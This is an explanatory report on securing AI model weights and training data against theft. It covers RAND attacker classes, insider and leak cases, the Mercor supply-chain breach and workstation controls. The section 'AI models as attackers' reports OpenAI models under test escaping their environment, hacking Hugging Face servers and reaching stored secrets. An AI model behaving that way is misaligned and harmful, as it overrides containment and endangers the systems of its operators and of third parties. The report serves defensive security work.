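# Securing developer workstations and inference endpoints: preventing the loss of AI model weights and training data

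## What is being protected, and how does it differ from ordinary company data?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence hold two assets that few other companies have, model weights and training data. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and compatible software can run the model. Training data is all the material a model learns from, including text from the public web, examples people wrote for the purpose, labels, and the instructions graders follow when they score a model's answers. Both assets are stored on fairly ordinary computers, such as servers in data centres and the machines of the people who build the models. Protecting them against exfiltration, the movement of data out of an organisation's systems without permission, therefore relies mostly on measures that banks and software companies already use. How well those measures carry over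 depends on the asset, because copying, altering or stealing part of a weights file has different consequences from doing the same to a customer record or a page of program code.

### One model and its copies

A large language model may have 70 billion parameters, or weights, which are numbers learned in training. Engineers gather and clean the training data and put it in shared storage. A training cluster, a large group of graphics processors (GPUs) working as one machine, reads the data in batches and adjusts the weights after each batch. Runs can last for weeks and hardware breaks down, so the training software regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights at that moment, usually split over several files. A checkpoint from which training can resume often also contains running averages that the training algorithm keeps for each weight, which can make it several times larger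 than the weights alone. Researchers compare checkpoints and sometimes go back to an old one, so old checkpoints accumulate in storage.

The company then does shorter training runs to teach the model from human-written examples and from people's judgements of its answers. Each run leaves more checkpoints, which researchers load onto other machines for testing. The finished weights then go to the servers that answer requests. Each server, or each group of servers if one is too small, loads a complete copy into the memory of its GPUs. An inference endpoint is the network address at which a model answers requests, together with the servers behind it ("inference" means running a trained model). A popular service needs many complete copies at once, often in several data centres, some of which may belong to a cloud provider or a customer.

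Copies can also reach workstations, meaning the laptops, desktops or remote desktops on which people develop models. An engineer who wants to try something without waiting for a server may download the files. Small models fit on an ordinary laptop's disk. For example, Mistral AI's *Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct-2501*, a freely available model with 24 billion parameters, comes as a single 47.1 GB file.

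*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) examines 38 ways of stealing weights, one of which is to find an additional, less secure copy. It also defines five security levels, from protection against amateurs to protection against the top-priority operations of the most capable states. From the second level up, weights must stay on servers and off local devices such as laptops. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that this rule eliminates entire categories of attack. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) also recommends this rule.

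A company that follows the rule still has to secure its workstations, because their users can open the storage that holds the weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which describes the company's defences against theft, sets out the steps of an attack. Attackers first get in, for instance by infecting an employee's laptop or stealing a password. They then widen their access until it covers the weights, and finally move the weights out without ever storing them on the laptop.

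The word "endpoint" is confusing here because it has two meanings. People who secure devices use it for a machine at the edge of the network where somebody works, and Anthropic counts laptops and phones among its "endpoint devices". For people who deploy models, it means a service that answers requests. The two have different weaknesses. A workstation runs a browser, receives email and stores its user's credentials, while an inference endpoint has to accept requests from strangers all day with a full set of weights loaded behind it.

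### How large the files are

The size of the weights follows from one multiplication:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

At 16 bits, a common precision, each parameter takes two bytes, so the 70-billion-parameter model fills 140 GB. At 4 bits it fills 35 GB. A model with 1.8 trillion parameters, the figure outside analysts have given for OpenAI's GPT-4, takes 3.6 TB at 16 bits and 900 GB at 4. Storing weights with fewer bits is called quantisation, and it reduces accuracy somewhat. Companies do it because a smaller model needs fewer GPUs. Red Hat reports a reduction in disk space of about 75%, as the formula predicts, for *Kimi-K2-Instruct-quantized.w4a16* (2025), its 4-bit version of a model with one trillion parameters.

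Real files are somewhat larger than the formula suggests. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released *Kimi K3* in July 2026. Its model card lists 2.8 trillion parameters and 4-bit weights, which should give 1.4 TB, but Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, reported 1.56 TB. The breakdown in *Kimi K3 GGUF*, a set of modified copies that the user qtum uploaded to the model-sharing site Hugging Face, explains the gap. About 2.72 trillion of the parameters take 4.25 bits each because the 4-bit format adds a shared scaling factor to every small block of weights, so they occupy 1.45 TB. The remaining parameters stay at 16 bits and add a little over 0.1 TB.

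Running a model takes more space than storing it, because the GPUs also need working memory. For a model with 123 billion parameters, Mistral lists about 297 GB of GPU memory at 16 bits per parameter and 75 GB at 4 bits. The weights alone would take up 246 GB and roughly 62 GB, respectively. A thief has to copy only the weights, but needs hardware with the larger amount of memory to run the model afterwards.

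For comparison, ten million customer records of one kilobyte each take up 10 GB. The source code of even a large program rarely exceeds a few gigabytes.

### What sets weights apart

Most of what a company spends on a model goes into producing these few files. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for the computing used to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief pays only to run the model, which RAND put in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). The thief also needs the architecture (the arrangement of the model's layers), but may be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

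Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that a stolen training method is useful only to a recipient with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it, but that such a recipient can use it for successive generations of models. Stolen weights can be used immediately, but they go out of date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A thief who just wants a capable model could therefore wait and get one free. Stealing weights is worthwhile for someone who wants what only the closed model can do now, or who wants to study a rival's work.

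Weights contain nothing a person could read, so they lack the telltale content that software guarding ordinary data often searches for, such as a sixteen-digit card number or the word "confidential". A weights file usually starts with a header that names the model's layers, but a thief can remove the header. The rest of the file is billions of numbers that look much like any other scientific or compressed data.

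A stolen model can also remain useful after its weights have been altered. A list of card numbers would be worthless if every digit were slightly changed, but a model's answers depend on sums over enormous numbers of weights, so small errors in each tend to cancel out. The smallest usable copy of Kimi K3 that qtum made takes up about 540 GB, roughly a third of the original. qtum cut most of the weights to under two bits each, then deleted 64 of the 896 "experts" in each layer that has them (experts are sub-networks, of which the model uses only a few for any one token). Perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts text, rose from 1.35 to 1.96, although deleting the experts accounted for almost none of the increase. When qtum tried an even less precise format, perplexity jumped to about 500,000 and the output was useless. These measurements come from a short test of twelve 512-token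 passages, so they are weak evidence of how such a copy would handle difficult work. They do show that a thief doesn't need the exact file, and that a defender who searches outgoing traffic for the exact file may miss an altered copy.

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an incomplete copy of a model is worth far less than a complete one. This is reasonable, because every answer passes through the model's layers in order, and a model with a third of its layers missing produces nonsense. The deleted experts are a slight exception, but qtum had usage statistics for every expert and removed the ones that contributed least, whereas a thief whose connection breaks off halfway is left with whatever arrived first. Half of a stolen customer database, by contrast, is worth about half as much as the whole.

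Most companies can keep their valuable data encrypted nearly all the time and decrypt only the record they need, but a company serving a model cannot do this with its weights. To produce a single token, the GPUs multiply the request by most of the weights, or by a large selection of them in a mixture-of-experts model, and ordinary hardware can do this only with unencrypted numbers. A complete, unencrypted copy of the weights therefore stays in memory for as long as the model is being served. Brown and colleagues model an attacker who has already broken into the inference server and found the weights there unencrypted. The company also cannot easily disconnect that server from the internet, because customers expect the service to be available online. RAND names this constraint as one of the assumptions behind its analysis.

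The owner can do very little after model weights are stolen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that nobody can recall deliberately published weights, because anyone can copy and modify them on their own computers. A thief may prefer to keep the stolen copy private, but the owner is no more able to get it back. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore calls for research into tools that trace the origin of harmful models already in circulation.

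A thief can use stolen weights without the developer's safeguards. Some safeguards are separate from the weights. Anthropic, for example, monitors for misuse and runs classifiers, smaller models that read requests and answers and block a narrow range of dangerous material. A thief who runs the model on other hardware avoids both. Other safeguards, such as refusing to help with weapons, are trained into the weights, but further training can remove them, and Anthropic considers this likely to be easy. Most stolen data does harm because of who sees it. Stolen weights can also do harm through what the thief makes the model do, and can harm people with no connection to the company.

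### What sets training data apart

Training data can include text from the web, which contains names, addresses and medical complaints. It may also include books and archives that the company licensed on condition that it keep them confidential, records of users' conversations, and unpublished material written by the company's own staff. A leak can therefore harm people who never dealt with the company and put it in breach of its contracts, as well as helping competitors. Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) recommends encryption, access controls and secure transfer for the stage at which developers collect and process data. It also recommends collecting less data and anonymising what remains. These last two measures have no ready counterpart for weights, because nobody can redact the sensitive parts of a model.

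Some of the most valuable data is made outside the company. Developers hire firms whose contractors write model answers, rank responses and check each other's work, and these contractors need to see the tasks and grading instructions to do the job. RAND lists vendors with access to information under supply-chain attacks, which arrive through software or a supplier the victim already trusts. People inside the company also read training data. A researcher who wants to know why a model answers badly will copy a few thousand examples onto a workstation and look through them, but hardly anyone would have reason to do that with weights.

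A curated dataset also reveals how the company works. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define algorithmic insights as the know-how behind better models, which excludes raw datasets but includes new methods of cleaning and selecting data. Anyone who has a dataset produced by such a method can infer the method, at least partly. Grading instructions reveal even more, because in them the developer states explicitly what it rewards.

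RAND left training data out of its 2024 analysis, partly because companies often scrape it from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers and so never had exclusive control of it. That reasoning applies to most of the text, but not to commissioned examples and grading instructions, which may exist nowhere else. The two kinds of data also differ greatly in size. RAND repeats a rumour that GPT-4 was trained on more than 10 TB of data, which is more than the model's own weights occupy. A hundred thousand commissioned examples of 500 words each come to about 300 MB, less than an hour-long video call can send.

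Someone who steals only the weights may also get part of the training data, because models memorise some passages of it.

### Weights and training data beside more familiar assets

The table compares both assets with a customer database and with source code, for which companies designed most of the existing protections.

| | Weights | Training data | Customer database | Source code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
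| Usual size | Tens of gigabytes to several terabytes | Terabytes of raw text; commissioned examples often under 1 GB | Gigabytes | Megabytes to a few gigabytes |
| Readable by a person | No | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Value of a fragment | Usually little | Considerable, if it is the right fragment | In proportion to the records in it | High, if it contains the key method |
| Effect of small changes | Still works | Still useful | Altered records lose their value | May stop working |
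| Who has to read it | Servers; people rarely | Researchers and contractors | Staff and programs, a few records at a time | Most engineers |
| The owner's options after a theft | Almost none | Warn the people concerned | Reset passwords, replace cards, warn customers | Replace any keys in it, fix exposed flaws |

The size of model weights is the defender's best advantage. RAND expects the terabytes in a leading model to make copying easier to notice and prevent, and Brown and colleagues agree that weights are harder to steal than customer records, which are much smaller. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that research methods lack this "size defense", since some are compact enough to leak in a conversation at a party. Size also helps much less against an employee with a portable drive than against theft over a network, where the company can measure traffic. Consumer drives of 4 TB fit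 in a pocket and would hold GPT-4 at the size analysts have given. Brown and colleagues exclude such an employee from their scenario. Quantisation can make the weights four times smaller, and compression designed for theft can shrink them further. Size offers little protection to a company whose best model has 24 billion parameters, or to one whose main asset is a folder of commissioned examples.

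A second advantage, which companies use less, is that most of engineers' work with models does not require free read access to the full weights, as RAND observes. A researcher can send prompts to a model, or start a test and collect the scores, through an interface that does not expose the weights. This arrangement would not work for source code, which programmers must read in order to change, and it would only partly work for training data.

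Because the value lies in a few files, a company can know where they are, put them behind one set of controls and log every access, but one successful theft takes everything. Most of the other differences favour the thief, who can disguise an unreadable file, make do with a degraded copy, find the weights unencrypted on any machine serving the model and remove the model's safeguards at leisure.

### The standard controls

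Three kinds of protection appear in nearly every security programme, and these differences affect each of them.

Data loss prevention (DLP) is software and rules that detect, block or log the movement of sensitive data, such as when somebody emails a file or copies it to a USB drive. DLP has to recognise the data first, which is easier with a grading manual than with model weights.

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) is software that records what happens on a device, such as which programs start and what they connect to, and reacts to signs of attack. "Endpoint" here means a device, although companies also install EDR on servers. EDR monitors behaviour, so it doesn't need to analyse what a file contains. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose five levels of protection for research methods. They ask for EDR on key devices at the first level and data loss prevention (DLP) only at the third,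 which is meant to stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders.

Encryption can protect data at rest, in transit or in use. Encryption at rest scrambles data on a disk, so someone who steals a laptop or drive cannot read it without the key, but it does not stop an intruder who has taken over a logged-in user's account. Encryption in transit protects data moving between machines. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, the part of Hodgson and colleagues' guide that follows a system from development to operation, recommends both for weights. Protecting weights while a model is answering requests requires encryption in use, which depends on a trusted execution environment, a hardware-protected area meant to keep data hidden even from the machine's administrator.

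## Who has taken weights or training data, and how?

How much of this protection a company needs depends on who wants the files. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a RAND study, lists 38 ways of stealing weights and sorts attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation. It draws on published cases and on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of whom held senior posts at leading AI companies.

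### Five classes of attacker

In the study, each class of attacker has a matching security level. A company is at level 3, for example, if its defences would probably stop a class 3 attacker.

| Class | People and time | Budget | Typical attackers | What the matching level should achieve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited skill, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; better hackers attacking at random | Probably stops them |
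| 2 | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Probably stops most |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider | Up to $1 million | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Probably stops them |
| 4 | A hundred specialists, a year, with a state's resources | Up to $10 million | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups | Probably stops most |
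| 5 | A thousand specialists, years, with methods years ahead of public knowledge | Up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states care about most | Could plausibly be claimed to stop most |

The classes describe operations, so the same people can appear in more than one. A skilled gang that sends one malicious email to thousands of companies belongs in the first class because it spends almost nothing on each. The budgets also understate what a state can do. An outsider might have to pay $500,000 for an unknown flaw in the Chrome browser, to take RAND's example, but an intelligence agency that already has one can reuse it at little extra cost.

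The third class includes both insiders and criminal syndicates. A disgruntled employee has far less money than a syndicate and usually less skill, but already has access. Nevo and colleagues judged that stopping either kind of attacker takes a comparable investment. The measures overlap only partly, so a company could keep out a criminal gang and still lose its weights to a senior member of its research team.

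The last row of the table is deliberately worded more weakly because the study concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable states, and that developing the missing measures might take around five years. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* has since described a design for a site intended to provide that protection. The facility would be strictly partitioned, with mathematically verified communication rules and data diodes, which let data through in only one direction. A company could build it with existing technology, but its software would be fixed and its outside connections limited. RAND therefore recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, which excludes ordinary commercial services with customers across the internet.

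### Which routes are open to whom

Nevo and colleagues divide their 38 routes into nine groups, from running unauthorised code to bribing staff and storming the building. They then scored each route from 1 (hardly feasible) to 5 (highly feasible) for each class. A score estimates how likely one operation is to succeed against an average technology company with only level 1 protection. Success means getting closer to the weights, since a real attack usually combines several routes. These are some of the scores:

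| Route | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 | Class 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving staff (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Using exposed passwords or keys | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding a less secure copy | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Exploiting a wrong setting | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Tampering with code the company builds on | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Going through a supplier that has information | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
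| Bribing or recruiting an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Reading stray signals from equipment | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

About a dozen of the 38 routes are probably feasible only for states. Most of the others don't require unusual skill. RAND mentions a USB cable sold for $180 that gives whoever planted it full remote control of a device.

The scores are rounded summaries of expert opinion, and some are more reliable than others. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and about the three weaker classes. They disagreed widely about stray signals and about how many otherwise undiscovered software flaws a state holds. Most were very unsure about the routes specific to AI. One of these is distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to copy its abilities. It scored no higher than 3 for any class. IBTimes UK's *US Names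 Six Chinese AI Firms* (2026) reports that by September 2026 US agencies were accusing six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models on an industrial scale.

RAND repeated the exercise for research methods, consulting 20 experts about 44 routes of attack. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reported that the experts thought even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, wrong settings, former employees and tampered software packages. The 2024 study had given amateurs the lowest possible score for tampering with code. The two sets of scores are not strictly comparable because they concern different assets, but the later study's explanation applies to both. AI developers build on a lot of open-source software, which is easy to tamper with.

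Neither study covers training data. The list for research methods probably suits it better, because many people handle training data too. The experts in the later study worried most about people, including employees who reveal too much in conversation or at a conference.

Anthropic's list of May 2025 is much shorter, with six routes. Two are the later steps of an attack, widening access and getting the weights out. The other four are ways in:

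- infecting or stealing employees' devices, or tricking employees out of their passwords
- compromising suppliers, such as the makers of software libraries and development tools, or the cloud provider
- breaking into offices to take devices or plant surveillance equipment, and coercing employees
- attacking servers that face the internet, or cloud storage with the wrong settings

Anthropic also said its new protections were meant to stop criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and states using broad, untargeted methods. They were not meant to stop states that target Anthropic specifically, or about ten other groups with comparable resources. The protections covered "basic" insiders, who have neither standing nor temporary access to systems that process model weights. Anthropic excluded insiders working for a state and "sophisticated" insiders, who have standing access to those systems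 or can request temporary access.

The terms "basic insider" and "sophisticated insider" are misleading, because the distinction has nothing to do with skill. An accountant who is an expert hacker would be a basic insider, while a new engineer who is allowed to request an hour's access to the weights would be a sophisticated one. The definition therefore excludes the employees best placed to steal the weights. RAND's third level is more demanding on this point, since it is meant to stop a senior researcher. Anthropic required a second person to approve each request for access to weights, which also makes theft harder for sophisticated insiders, but it did not claim that this was enough to stop them.

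### Employees

In the best-documented theft by an insider at an AI company, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, moved more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents from the company's network to a personal Google Cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. TechSpot reports that the documents described Google's own AI chips, its GPU systems and the software that lets thousands of chips work together. The theft involved neither weights nor training data.

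Prosecutors first charged Ding in March 2024, when the US Department of Justice alleged that he had been secretly trying to go into business with Chinese competitors while taking Google's technology. In early 2026, after an 11-day trial, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing them to benefit a foreign state, in this case China, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The maximum penalty is 10 years for each count of theft and 15 for each count of espionage, according to Axios' *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for China* (2026).

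According to the 2024 indictment, Ding copied text from Google's files into the Notes application on his company MacBook, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them. Because the PDFs were new files, a tool looking for copies of the originals would not have matched them. A cap on outgoing traffic would not have helped either, since two thousand pages of plain text take up about 6 MB and he spread the work over eleven months. Someone could take grading instructions or a few thousand commissioned training examples in the same way, but not weights, because hundreds of gigabytes of numbers are too much to paste into a notes program.

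In August 2025 xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued a former engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI. The complaint alleged that the engineer had copied confidential material from a company laptop to personal storage before leaving. This is only one side's account, so it deserves much less weight than a jury's verdict.

### People who were allowed to have the files

People who had legitimately received the weights of leading models have leaked them. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta sent takedown notices, but by then users were sharing copies with each other. The largest model takes up 130 GB at 16 bits per parameter, which is small enough to download over a home internet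 connection in a day.

No one disputes that Meta's weights leaked, but the public record doesn't show who was responsible. The leak didn't require breaking into Meta, because the company had given complete copies to people whose computers it did not control. Meta's own security could not protect those copies.

RAND writes that at least one of the most capable models of its time has leaked irreversibly, "and arguably two". The second case is a model from the French company Mistral, which appeared on Hugging Face in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. The leaked copy was quantised and carried a hidden watermark, which can help trace a copy's origin but did not prevent or reverse the leak.

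Both cases are hard to place in a ranking of attackers by money and skill. Whoever leaked LLaMA needed only an approved request for access and a file-sharing program. Customers could also leak the weights of any model a developer installs on their own servers, unless the hardware there prevents them from reading the weights.

### Storage left open

In September 2023 the security company Wiz disclosed that Microsoft's AI researchers had exposed 38 TB of internal data. The researchers had put a download link in a public GitHub repository to share some image-recognition models. The link carried its own permission, so anyone who had it could use it without logging in. Somebody had set that permission to cover the entire storage account instead of just one folder.

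The account also contained backups of two employees' workstations, in which Wiz found passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal chat messages. Even if the workstations were secure, their protections did not cover copies of their disks in a badly configured account. Visitors could also change and delete files, so an attacker could have planted malicious code in the models that other researchers were downloading.

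Wiz showed that anyone with the link could have copied the data, but not that anyone had. Microsoft closed the access after Wiz reported it and stated that no customer data had been exposed. The case shows how easily large amounts of data become public by mistake. Nevo and colleagues gave even amateurs a score of 2 for exploiting a wrong setting, and here they would have needed only to click on a link.

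### Suppliers: the Mercor breach

Mercor, a company that hires specialists in fields such as medicine, law and literature to produce training data, confirmed a breach in spring 2026. Investors have valued the three-year-old company at $10 billion, and its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). One successful attack on such a supplier could expose material from several competing developers.

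The attack reached Mercor through LiteLLM, an open-source library for sending requests to many different AI models. A group called TeamPCP used a LiteLLM maintainer's account to publish two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the public site from which Python programmers install packages. The attackers uploaded them directly, bypassing the project's normal release process, according to LiteLLM's explanation in TechInformed. About a week earlier, attackers had compromised Trivy, a tool that scans software for security flaws. LiteLLM's maintainers used Trivy in their automated checks, and they believe this is how the attackers got hold of the account.

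Reports differ on the date of the LiteLLM attack. SecurityWeek's *Mercor Hit by LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* gives 27 March. LiteLLM gave 24 March, and the security company Trend Micro advised anyone who had updated on or after the 24th to assume their keys had been stolen. The earlier date is more likely to be right because it comes from the project itself and a separate technical analysis supports it. The malicious versions were online for about 40 minutes.

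That was long enough because so many systems install new versions automatically. The code collected cloud passwords, the keys that engineers use to log in to servers, and secrets from Kubernetes, a system that manages large groups of servers. According to Trend Micro, developers noticed the code because a bug made it start copies of itself without end until the machine crashed. Without that bug, the theft might have continued for much longer.

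Mercor confirmed that the LiteLLM attack had affected it and brought in outside investigators, but how much data it lost is uncertain. SecurityWeek reported that the extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen 4 TB, while The Record put the group's claim at hundreds of gigabytes. Mercor's spokesperson did not immediately answer The Record's questions about the claim. *Mercor's 4TB Data Heist*, a post on a personal blog, breaks the larger figure down into 939 GB of source code, a 211 GB user database, and about 3 TB of stored files that included video interviews, passport scans and social security numbers.

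Extortionists have reason to exaggerate, although a group calling itself Lapsus$ did steal source code from Microsoft in 2022. If the 4 TB figure is correct, copying the data took far longer than the 40 minutes the packages were available. At one gigabit per second, the transfer would take about nine hours. The packages would have supplied the keys, and someone would then have used those keys to copy the data.

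The AI developers reacted before anyone had established the facts. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*, citing WIRED, reports that Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI continued its projects as it investigated whether its training data had leaked. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) adds that Anthropic was also investigating and that a class action concerned more than 40,000 people.

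The Next Web also describes the developers' training methods as exposed, but the evidence available in early April 2026 did not establish this. Mercor had not confirmed the extent of the loss, and OpenAI was still investigating whether its data was involved. The blog's breakdown of the allegedly stolen data has no separate entry for customers' tasks or grading instructions, though the source code or stored files could have contained some. It mostly lists personal information about contractors, who had handed over their passports to get work.

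The Mercor case suggests that RAND's 2024 scores were too low for training data. RAND gave criminals a 2 out of 5 for going through a supplier that has information, but it was rating the theft of weights, which, unlike training data, few suppliers hold. Attackers can also reach developers directly through software packages, and an attack on the TanStack packages reached devices at OpenAI. But a developer with perfectly secure workstations could still have lost its grading instructions through Mercor.

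### AI models as attackers

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed an attack that fits none of RAND's classes. *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that during a test, OpenAI's models broke out of their testing environment and hacked into another AI company. That company was the model-sharing site Hugging Face. *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (International Business Times, 2026) reported in August that the models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, and that they also got into OpenAI's own systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets.

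Secrets of this kind are passwords and keys rather than weights or training data, but they can open the storage where a company keeps both. RAND classifies operations by their staff, months and budget, which are poor measures of software that can work through the night in many copies. Anthropic defines insiders on the assumption that they are employees, so its definitions don't help much either. A model under test resembles an insider in one respect, in that it is already running on the company's machines when the attack begins.

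### Thefts that nobody has reported

As of early December 2026, no outside theft of a leading laboratory's weights appears to have been publicly confirmed, though such thefts may have occurred. Authorised recipients leaked LLaMA and the Mistral model, Ding took documents, and the confirmed facts about Mercor concern a supplier.

The absence of public cases is stronger evidence against theft if thefts are more likely to become public. Suppose outsiders had stolen weights five times, and each theft independently had a 10% chance of becoming public. The probability of seeing no public case would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If each theft had a 50% chance of becoming public, the probability would be 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

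The higher rate may be closer to the truth for criminals, since extortionists have to advertise what they have stolen to be paid. It is almost certainly much too high for states. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND adds that most intrusions by advanced groups go undiscovered for years. Theft also leaves the owner's files in place, so a company that has kept poor records of access may find no sign of it. The lack of public cases is therefore reasonable evidence that criminals are not regularly stealing and selling the weights of leading models, but very weak evidence about intelligence agencies.

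The known cases are also a skewed sample of how weights and data get out. The LLaMA leak became public because the leaker wanted others to have the model, the Microsoft exposure because a security company went looking, and the claims about Mercor because somebody wanted money. A spy who copies a checkpoint and runs it privately has no reason to publish it or demand money, so the theft could stay unknown. Counting public cases would therefore make careless sharing and criminals who announce their thefts look like the main danger, whether or not they are.

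Companies that detect a theft may keep it quiet to avoid alarming customers and investors. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) outlines three schemes for holding AI developers to common security standards, all of which would require developers to report incidents. These reports would give an overseer a better count of thefts than newspapers can, but would still omit thefts that companies hadn't noticed.

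## How is a machine-learning workstation secured?

Malware on a developer's machine can usually do whatever the developer can do. A company can make the machine harder to take over, and it can keep fewer valuable assets on the machine or accessible from it. Published device standards mostly cover preventing takeover. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, maintains the AI Controls Matrix, a list of security controls for AI. The Alliance's guidance for companies that develop models, *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), includes fourteen device controls under the heading "Universal Endpoint Management".

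### The device controls and their limits

The table covers the controls that bear most directly on theft, apart from approved tool lists and DLP.

| Control | Advice to model developers | What it stops | What it does not stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | List every device that can reach company data; log additions and removals | Forgotten machines that nobody updates | An attack on a listed machine |
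| Enforced baseline | Turn off direct root login, replace secrets on a schedule, pull machines that no longer comply | Attacks that rely on careless settings | Malware running with the user's own permissions |
| Patching | Critical fixes promptly, after a trial on a few machines | Attacks on known flaws | Attacks on unknown flaws |
| Screen lock | After about five minutes, on remote desktops too | A passer-by at an unattended desk | Anyone attacking over the network |
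| Disk encryption | The whole disk; no models or training data on unencrypted devices | The thief of a switched-off laptop | Malware in a logged-in session |
| Anti-malware or EDR | On every machine; scan code, datasets and model files | Known malware and some suspicious behaviour | New malware that behaves like a developer's tools |
| Host firewall | Block incoming connections; limit outgoing ones to known services | Strangers connecting to an open port | Theft through a permitted service |
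| Remote locate and wipe | Enrol portable devices; wipe after a reported theft | A thief who lets the laptop go online | A thief who keeps it offline |
| Contractors' devices | Issue company laptops where possible; accept logins only from approved devices | A stolen password used from another machine | A contractor copying what the job requires them to see |

Little of this guidance is specific to AI. The Cloud Security Alliance's older matrix for cloud services, explained in *Implementing CCM* (2026), has fourteen device controls with the same names. The AI version adds some details, such as scanning model files for malicious content. Both documents offer expert advice without tests of how well the controls work, so the right-hand columns above are based on how each mechanism operates.

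Disk encryption protects a laptop best when it is off, because the key is not in memory. A sleeping laptop usually still has the key in memory. Once the user has logged in, the operating system decrypts files for any program running under the user's account, including malware. A screen lock also matters, because someone who takes an unlocked laptop can read its files without the key.

A wipe command works only if it reaches the device, and overwriting the large disks that machine learning needs takes time. At 500 megabytes per second, a 4 TB disk takes over two hours. The Cloud Security Alliance suggests destroying the disk's encryption key instead, which makes everything on the disk unreadable at once. It also advises companies to treat extremely sensitive model data on a wiped device as possibly compromised, unless they have high confidence in the encryption and the speed of the wipe.

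Attackers also target the system that sends these commands. Petri's *CISA Warns Attackers Abused Microsoft Intune to Wipe Devices in Stryker Cyberattack* describes how attackers used Intune, a device management product, against the medical technology company Stryker. In March 2026 CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, urged other organisations to tighten control of such systems. It recommended requiring a second administrator's approval for wiping devices, deploying applications and running scripts, according to the legal blog Alston Privacy. For a company guarding weights, the last two are more dangerous than wiping, because an intruder could use them to install a program on every researcher's machine at once.

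Contractors are harder to cover, largely because there are so many of them. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of that report, puts the number of people at Anthropic's human-feedback vendors at roughly 50,000 between May 2025 and April 2026. Buying each of them a $1,000 laptop would cost $50 million. Requiring encryption and current antivirus software by contract is cheaper and gives the company someone to hold responsible, but it doesn't keep malware off the device.

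Secure devices also don't help when the weak point is elsewhere. In April 2026, as rud.is recounts, contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an API key, a password that programs use. The key gave them access to models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took weights. Even perfectly maintained laptops would not have prevented the breach, because the contractors were legitimate users of the platform.

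### Why these machines are hard to manage

Machine-learning work usually runs on Linux, often with several versions of the same software side by side, whereas most office laptops run Windows or macOS and their users rarely need to change the system.

Security software misses some activity on any system, and researchers have demonstrated a serious gap on Linux. Many Linux monitoring tools watch system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel, the core of the operating system. In April 2025 the security company ARMO published Curing, a demonstration program that reads files and sends data through io_uring, a kernel feature that lets programs queue operations without making the usual system call for each one. ARMO reported that the open-source monitor Falco did not detect this activity. Google had already disabled io_uring on its production servers in 2023 because so many kernel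 attacks used it. ARMO sells a competing product and tested only one technique, so its result does not show how much Linux monitoring tools miss overall.

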